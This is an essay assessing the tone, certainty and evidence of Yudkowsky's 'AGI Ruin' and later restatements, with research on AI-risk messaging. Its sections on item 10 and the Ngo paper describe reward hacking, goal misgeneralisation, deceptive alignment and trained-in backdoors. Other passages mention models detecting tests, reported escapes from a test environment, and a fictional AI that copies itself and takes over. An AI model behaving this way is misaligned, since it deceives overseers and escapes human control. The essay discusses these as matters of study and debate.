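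Another defence does apply to Section C. One commenter was much more wary of a rule against discussing how good particular people are at something than of a rule against sounding "shouty or aggressive". The commenter argued that people can censor their tone and still think clearly, but will think worse if certain subjects are forbidden. For example, a hospital can ban shouting with little harm, but patients may die if it bans discussion of which surgeons have the best results.

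This is the best defence, because whether anyone else can do Yudkowsky's work matters to humanity's chances. But it justifies raising the subject of item 41, not the tone he used. If people can soften their tone with little harm to their thinking, Yudkowsky could have done so too. He also had only weak evidence that nobody else could have written the list.

### Pessimism, certainty and insult

After Yudkowsky replied, the sympathetic reader came back to correct an impression. The reader had not asked him to stop criticising people, or to stop saying that doom was overwhelmingly likely, but only to avoid criticism that was vague or hard to interpret. Other critics drew similar lines, and between them they separated three things that Yudkowsky combines:

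- **Pessimism** is the judgement that the outlook is very bad.
- **Certainty** is the claim to know this almost beyond doubt.
- **Insult** is disparagement of the people working on the problem.

Someone can accept any of these without the others. Christiano's 20 percent estimate is pessimistic by ordinary standards, and he objected mainly to the certainty. The reader who wanted an editor to remove the insults did not object to the pessimism.

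A critic in the "Why privately?!" exchange defended Yudkowsky's pessimism and even his anger. The critic wrote that it would be unfair to say Yudkowsky should never be angry after giving his whole life to the field, and wrong to pretend that things were better than they were. But the critic objected to his saying, in effect, that bad ideas were drowning the field. People with something to contribute might withhold it because they couldn't tell whether he meant them.

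This is why vague criticism can do more damage than a named attack. Suppose that ten researchers out of a hundred are doing work that deserves the criticism, and forty others wrongly suspect that theirs does too. A general insult then wrongly discourages four people for every one it correctly describes. If Yudkowsky had criticised the ten projects by name, those researchers could have answered him, and the other forty would not have been discouraged.

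Yudkowsky's certainty is easier to defend than his insults. If he really thinks extinction is nearly certain, giving a milder figure to keep readers comfortable would be dishonest and would leave his critics without a clear claim to dispute. They disagree with the belief itself. Still, readers can feel the urgency without sharing his certainty, because even a 20 percent chance that humanity loses control of its future would justify an enormous effort to prevent it.

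Christiano credited the list with making rhetorical and teaching points that other people were not making and that he himself was "definitely not hitting". He also thought a sense of urgency was right, but he was unsure of the net effect of the extreme tone.

The person who linked to Christiano's reply on the EA Forum thought it lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's post. They mostly approved of the oomph because it drew attention to important topics, but felt a bit sad that the piece attracting the most attention did not seem to be the most accurate. When LessWrong's staff chose to feature Christiano's reply, they noted that Yudkowsky's views did not reflect a consensus, and they did not want one set of views to get all the attention.

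Calm prose can also sway people for the wrong reasons. A reader without technical knowledge thought Christiano's account fit reality better than Yudkowsky's, but wondered whether this was only because of Christiano's language and detail. They concluded that people without expertise should be very careful about basing major life decisions on either account. Christiano's calm tone also didn't lose him much of an audience on LessWrong, where his reply scored almost as highly as Yudkowsky's list, though presumably it got some of that attention because it was a reply to the list.

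### Does alarm move people?

Yudkowsky's defence depends partly on the empirical claim that a more alarming message will get people to act when a polite one has not. Psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to change what people do by frightening them, for decades.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing disagreement about whether frightening messages work. Opponents say that these messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases, while supporters say that they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, but the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

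Messages meant to frighten people reliably do so. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments, with 3,044 participants in total, on messages about the dangers of bad driving. In the studies that measured fear, with 619 participants, the correlation between seeing a message and feeling afraid was 0.64. The message therefore accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in fear, a large effect for psychology. But road-safety campaigners want people to drive better, and earlier experiments had given inconsistent results on whether frightened people do.

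Research on vaccination shows the same gap between feeling and doing. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. In general, fear appeals made people look for more information, talk about vaccination, view it more favorably and intend to get vaccinated. The effects were stronger on attitudes than on intentions. Only one study measured what people then did. Its participants saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and the two groups were equally likely to get the vaccine.

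Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because one person can do little about it. Researchers who had compared several ways of communicating about climate change wrote in Scientific American that "doom and gloom" messages made people more likely to spread the word. These messages did not change people's beliefs or their support for climate policy, and they reduced the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation did more to strengthen beliefs and policy support. If the list had the same effects as the gloomy messages, it would have attracted many readers and links but led few people to do difficult work.

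Since 2025 several groups have tested messages about AI itself. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

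Trippenbach and colleagues think reminders of death make people defensive, and name "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a message likely to have this effect. Their results only partly fit this explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring mass death to mind, did better than messages about extinction. The researchers suspect that world events raised the scores for the weapons messages. Alternatively, people may find a familiar danger easier to imagine, which is also one of the researchers' explanations for the poor result on extinction.

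The method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message may still be better than saying nothing. It also tested single sentences on the general public, whereas Yudkowsky wrote a long post for readers who already knew the basic arguments. The researchers suggest that people in AI safety are unusual in being able to hear such warnings and act on them. That would explain how Yudkowsky could frighten a few LessWrong readers into changing their lives while the same approach failed with most people.

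In March 2026 the Social Change Lab reported a British randomised trial that measured willingness to act more directly. In it, 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of how strongly each harm moved people to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This gives some support to the commenter who wanted more confrontation, though people who are already inclined to act may also get angry more easily.

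Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people who had read dramatic warnings were still concerned about current problems such as bias and misinformation. Their three online experiments, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, tested the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from these harms. According to the University of Zurich, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

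Campaigners may be able to combine the two. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the case for safety rules that appealed to all the groups began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped control, and only then to catastrophe. Yudkowsky's order is nearly the opposite, since item 2 of his list already describes everyone dying at the same moment.

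The most encouraging result for Yudkowsky's side comes from a talk that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he and Yudkowsky wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey in which audience members estimated, before and after the event, the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

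Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this makes the change look larger than it was because people chose from broad ranges. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

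Kestin and Soares had no control group, and they acknowledge that people who have just heard such a talk may feel pressure to report more concern. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own argument. The audience chose to attend and was already ten times as pessimistic as the median AI researcher who answered a similar question in 2023. Still, the result suggests that a frightening argument can persuade newcomers when the speaker is patient and takes objections. It does not show how long the change lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

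None of these experiments tested the effect of insulting readers. So far, the evidence that harshness helps comes mostly from a few readers who said it had helped them. To test this, researchers could write one pessimistic argument with and without disparaging remarks about the people it is meant to persuade, and give each reader one version at random.

### Blunt warnings in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies were making blunt statements about extinction to a much larger audience than LessWrong's. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*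 (2026) reported that the post received over 110 million views within about a day.

Evan Hubinger, who wrote the top-rated comment under Yudkowsky's list and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In the full text, which the writer Cal Newport reproduced in a critical essay, Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. *AISN #81* notes that he judged current models to be low-risk.

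Hubinger's post is as blunt as anything in the list, and his remark about the missing plan is close to item 42. But he gave a probability and a time period, marked the estimate as his own, and did not insult anyone. He also did not need a figure near 100 percent to alarm people. Axios described odds of 10 or 20 percent as "chilling" and reported an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers discuss such numbers.

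Coxon spoke out because of recent developments. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved and now regularly recognised when people were testing them. He left because of this and the pressure to win. He called the word "doom" "kind of silly" and preferred to point out that serious industry leaders were on record about the possibility of extinction.

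Fortune counted his departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety from the leading AI labs since 2023. More than 1,100 employees of these companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, had signed an open letter in July 2026 after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment.

The reporter Emily Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, which was what people were supposed to do. She wrote that posts like his left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The employees who signed the July letter had made a specific request, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. This gave readers who shared their alarm something to ask for too.

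## Can the same case be made in a calmer, sourced form?

Mowshowitz hoped someone else would write a version of the list without the rants. Nobody wrote exactly that, but between 2022 and 2025 several people restated all or part of the case. A LessWrong user summarised it, Bensinger argued for it in two essays, three researchers published a paper on its central technical worry, and Yudkowsky wrote a book with Soares. If readers objected mainly to Yudkowsky's manner, they should have objected less to these versions. The comparison is rough, because the writers had different audiences and most of them changed the claims as well as the manner.

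### Order and premises

*Summary of "AGI Ruin"* stays closest to the original. Its author found Yudkowsky's post too long and poorly organised, and regrouped the items under plain headings. The author also explained some terms and added everyday examples, such as a cleaning robot that is supposed to make sure it sees no mess, and closes its eye instead of tidying up. The summary drops the sarcasm and loses some of the original's force. For example, Yudkowsky insists that somebody must perform a pivotal act, but the summary's author writes only that we "might need" an AGI to do so.

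The author kept Yudkowsky's claims that other researchers are not making real progress and that only he can write a document like the list, but reported them in an even tone. Anyone who resented those claims in the original would probably resent them here too, so the claims themselves caused some of the offence.

One commenter, who wanted the summary to suit general readers, proposed cutting the whole section on pivotal acts, calling it "wildly inappropriate" for a technology executive or a senior military officer. The summary's author kept the section as a key part of the original, but removed the example of burning all GPUs and described a pivotal act more generally, as something that reduces existential risk. A newcomer could take that to mean something as mild as a new safety standard. Yudkowsky had used the GPU example to show how drastic the act would have to be, so removing it also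 removed some of his argument.

Bensinger started afresh in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Most of its ten reasons can be followed with little knowledge of machine learning. In one, he imagines picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve something enormously difficult, such as running a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He argues that most such plans would include gathering resources and removing threats, so carrying one out would very probably kill everyone. He thinks current methods are on course to produce something more like a random plan than like the work of brilliant human scientists.

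He leaves out nearly all the list's attacks on safety researchers, and his conclusion is milder. He calls the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless" and says he would be optimistic if he learned that AGI was 200 years away. He argues that there are many ways to fail and few to succeed, but he doesn't think this settles the matter, because NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once.

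The commenters argued about substance. One asked whether an AI would have to wait for slow physical experiments before it could discover new science, and a reply conceded that this might delay disaster by some months. Another commenter compared Bensinger to a hunter-gatherer who can't imagine how anyone could build airliners without enslaving half of society. Someone else, evidently frightened despite the calm prose, found the reasoning simple and solid, and wrote that learning of a flaw in it "would help me sleep better at night".

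The philosopher David Chalmers then asked for a standard version of the argument, with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger obliged in May 2023 with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, though he warned that people's real reasons were an accumulation of evidence and not a neat proof. He writes about "STEM-level AGI", an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. He usually calls such an AI "early" if somebody builds it within five years of the moment when a developer correctly recognises that it could have one working within a year. In shortened form, his premises are:

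1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can.
2. Without such breakthroughs, they won't value human survival.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will make early ones capable enough to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs of both kinds are very unlikely to come in time, then, given the first three premises, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone.
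5. Breakthroughs of both kinds are very unlikely to come in time.

He puts forward each of the first three "as a strong default", and concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone.

Setting the argument out as premises lets readers see which steps to challenge. Bensinger himself notes that three strong defaults may not add up to "very likely". If premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 each have a probability of 90 percent, given the ones before, the chance that all four hold is about 66 percent (0.9⁴). For that chance to reach 90 percent, each would need a probability of about 97 percent. The total risk could be higher, since people might also die in a way the argument leaves out.

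Premise 5 looks weakest. Bensinger states it as very likely, but in defending it he says he "weakly" predicts no breakthroughs. He adds that he doesn't need so strong a premise, because a breakthrough might not be enough. That is true, but he would then have to defend a different premise, and he thinks MIRI has never written a central argument for this part of the case. A gap like this would be much harder to find in Yudkowsky's list.

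Bensinger links to dozens of sources, but most are by Yudkowsky or his MIRI colleagues, so they add less support than their number suggests. For the claim that developers won't be able to give an early AGI safe enough goals, he cites, among other texts, 26 items from the list itself, which offer nothing new to a sceptic who has already read it.

### References and experiments

In contrast, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann cite well over a hundred works, many of them experiments, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They complain that earlier writers mostly argued in abstract terms, or discussed deep learning informally and with little reference to research. Much of the list's Section B is about the same worry as their paper, though they weren't rewriting the list and cover only part of its subject.

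Ngo and colleagues begin by assuming that developers will build AGI by training a large network to predict data, then adjusting it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the system for outputs that people rate highly. They argue that a system trained this way could learn to exploit its raters' mistakes when it expects not to be caught. It could also acquire goals that conflict with what people want, and seek power to achieve them.

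Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave feedback to an AI that was supposed to grab a ball with a claw. The AI learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only looked as if it were holding the ball. Ngo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 knew facts about itself, such as how its developers had trained it, and it answered 85 percent of a set of difficult questions correctly.

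Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) reach a much weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's, and it weakened between drafts. In August 2022 Ngo posted an earlier version, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, in which he wrote that without substantial action AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals. In the later paper, the three write that AGIs "could" learn to pursue such goals. They presented it for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as a position paper, which defends a view instead of reporting a new discovery. They warn that many of their concepts are still abstract and informal.

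Ngo and colleagues give no probability of extinction and don't discuss pivotal acts. They also disagree with Section C, where Yudkowsky expects more money to produce mostly noise. They think the field was so small until recently that many fruitful lines of research remain to be found. They still call the deployment of power-seeking AGIs "an unacceptable risk".

Their paper best answers the complaint that the list has no references, and it has the mildest conclusion of these versions. Academic caution is probably only part of the reason. The experiments they cite show that certain failures are possible, and sometimes common, in systems that can't do much harm. No experiment had shown that such failures were nearly certain in systems that could do a lot of harm, so anyone who kept strictly to the evidence would have had to give a probability well below 1.

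### Item 10 in three versions

Item 10 is a good claim to compare across versions because it is about machine learning rather than people. Yudkowsky argues there that developers have to train an AI in safe conditions and then rely on it in dangerous ones, a change researchers call a distributional shift.

*Summary of "AGI Ruin"* says the shift "may break" many alignment techniques. It gives the example that cooperative behaviour is a reliable sign of a cooperative AI only while the AI is weak, because a superintelligence could be pretending. The example makes the claim easier to understand but adds no evidence for it.

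Ngo and colleagues divide the problem into two parts. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI remains competent in new conditions but pursues something its developers did not intend. They cite an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. There were more boxes than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When researchers tested the AI with more keys than boxes, it kept skilfully collecting keys it couldn't use.

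Hubinger and his co-authors warned in 2019 of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training only to protect a goal of its own. Once it can tell that training is over, it no longer has that reason to behave well.

They also offer evidence that parts of this second process are possible. When they asked GPT-4 whether particular news articles could have been in its initial training data, it was right every time, though they point out that this differs from telling training from deployment. In a later revision they added a 2024 study by Hubinger and others, who trained models to behave well when the date suggested training and badly when it suggested deployment. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. Hubinger's team had trained it in deliberately, so the study doesn't show that such behaviour would arise by itself.

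In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares strongly restate the claim, but support it with an analogy instead of experiments. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the national security site Lawfare, quotes them as saying that an AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They suggest that trusting such tests is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus objects that they don't make clear why the two regimes should be so sharply separated. If AIs improve gradually, people could use each generation to help make the next one safe.

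Kraus's objection works better against misgeneralisation than against deception. If progress is gradual, the last AI too weak to kill everyone will be only slightly weaker than the first one that can. A misgeneralised goal, like the AI's preference for keys, would probably be visible in both. But a deceptive AI might behave perfectly until it had a real chance of winning, so even a small increase in capability could be enough to change its behaviour. The Mars analogy doesn't distinguish between these two failures, so the more academic version of item 10 is also more useful for judging the critics' objections.

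### The book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for people who had not followed the debate. They replaced the numbered items of "AGI Ruin" with chapters that each open with a parable. They avoided the term "AGI" because people disagree about what it means, and wrote instead about artificial superintelligence, which exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They explain how engineers "grow" an AI by adjusting billions of numbers without understanding what the numbers do. Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world.

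They also proposed an international ban on work that could lead to superintelligence, with monitoring for anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024.

Their central claim is still that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

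Reviewers disagreed about the book's tone. Huntington (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review for the journal Family Medicine, found it "not shrill". He contrasted the book with predictions about the Y2K computer bug and told family doctors that human extinction was relevant to their patients. Lawson (2025), who edits a British journal for general practitioners, wrote in a piece also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book's message seemed so melodramatic that he almost blushed to write it down. A Washington Post review, also published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, called the book "less a manual than a polemic" and compared it to a missive from "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored".

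The reviewers were all reading the same text, so how calm it seems must depend partly on the reader. Someone who finds the thesis plausible may take it as a sober warning, but "everyone dies" will sound melodramatic to anyone who thinks the thesis is absurd, however it is worded.

The parables annoyed several reviewers. The Washington Post's reviewer thought they talked "both down and up to the reader". Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review for the Spectator, noticed that the sceptics in them tend to scoff at a wiser, more worried character shortly before dying horribly. The imaginary readers in Yudkowsky's list play a similar part. Even a polite parable of this kind presents the sceptic as a fool, and sceptical readers can tell that the fool represents them.

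Other complaints were about evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* said the book offered "a daisy chain of thought experiments" where an extraordinary claim required extraordinary evidence. Ball praised the book's explanation of how current models work, but thought it skipped the steps from those models to an AI that could kill everyone, including why safeguards would fail. He also complained that the two men often admit they are outside their expertise but still make "huge, confident recommendations". A month later, Barnett and colleagues charged that the book's theory is unfalsifiable.

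Kraus admired the prose but disputed the analogies, which compare alignment to the engineering of space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but answer that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus points out that this is another analogy, and that one could reply that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas superintelligence has so far developed from fairly harmless chat assistants. He also notes that no engineer could pause evolution to run a test, which resembles Christiano's 2022 point about animal breeding.

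In the Sable story, an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds it very implausible that this would still be true when an AI was that capable. He thinks visible disruptions, such as job losses and deepfake scams, could alarm the public and lead governments to act before then. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks it would take a separate book to assess that claim.

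Some readers liked the book much better. A review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in India's World called it "a detailed argument" and found it more unsettling than most books about technology. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security adviser to the US president, who calls their case for near-certain annihilation compelling. Publishers choose favourable endorsements, so this one doesn't show how typical his reaction was, but it does show that the argument can persuade people outside LessWrong.

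Reviewers who approved of the message did not always like the writing. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was unfortunately "such a chore to read". Kraus's verdict was nearly the opposite. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reviewer on the EA Forum had looked forward to a clear explanation of why experts were worried, and was disappointed.

### Which complaints went away

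Few of these reviewers compared the book with Yudkowsky's earlier writing, and two who did reached different conclusions. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, thought the book was mostly a better-written version of what the two men had already said. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, found it "marginally less condescending" than their previous work but "significantly less coherent", and advised newcomers to read the old blog posts instead.

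Collier's main example was fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump from below human ability to far above it. She thought the argument that humanity gets only one attempt depends on such a jump, because otherwise people could learn from AIs that were only slightly weaker than the dangerous one. The book covers the idea in two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier draft of her review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff, but she was not convinced. If she is right, making the case easier to read meant largely leaving out a premise it needs.

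Collier also found some of the old contempt for other researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people with more hopeful plans to alchemists announcing how to turn lead into gold. She objected that these people take the problem seriously but disagree with the two men about how AI will progress.

Complaints about disorder and missing definitions mostly don't apply to Bensinger's essays, and complaints about missing references mostly don't apply to the paper by Ngo and colleagues. Neither Bensinger nor Ngo's group repeats the claim that nobody else could have written the list. In their reviews, Kraus and Collier repeated the charge of overconfidence and, in slightly different words, Christiano's objection to the argument from the first critical try. The overconfidence charge lost its force only where the writers had also given up the near-certainty, so we can't tell from these versions whether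 a calm, well-sourced case for a probability near 1 would satisfy anyone.

Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* reproduces a conversation that comes closer to testing this. Aryeh Englander, who had opened the thread for basic questions, told Yudkowsky that he thought he understood the main arguments but not why some people were so sure. He said that Christiano, Shah and Hanson all had different models of the problem, that most such models implied a much lower risk, and that giving them any weight should therefore bring the estimate down.

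Yudkowsky asked whether you could make a badly designed flying machine fly by recruiting more and more optimists, each with a different theory of why it should. Englander was not sure he followed the argument. Yudkowsky answered that every doomed world contains "a chorus of people claiming we're not doomed", and that he wanted to be able to notice doom despite them.

Yudkowsky is right that the existence of optimists is weak evidence, since there would be some either way. But Englander had said explicitly that he didn't mean random optimists. He was asking how Yudkowsky could be so sure his model was better than those of other people who had studied the problem, and Yudkowsky's point about the chorus of optimists doesn't answer that.
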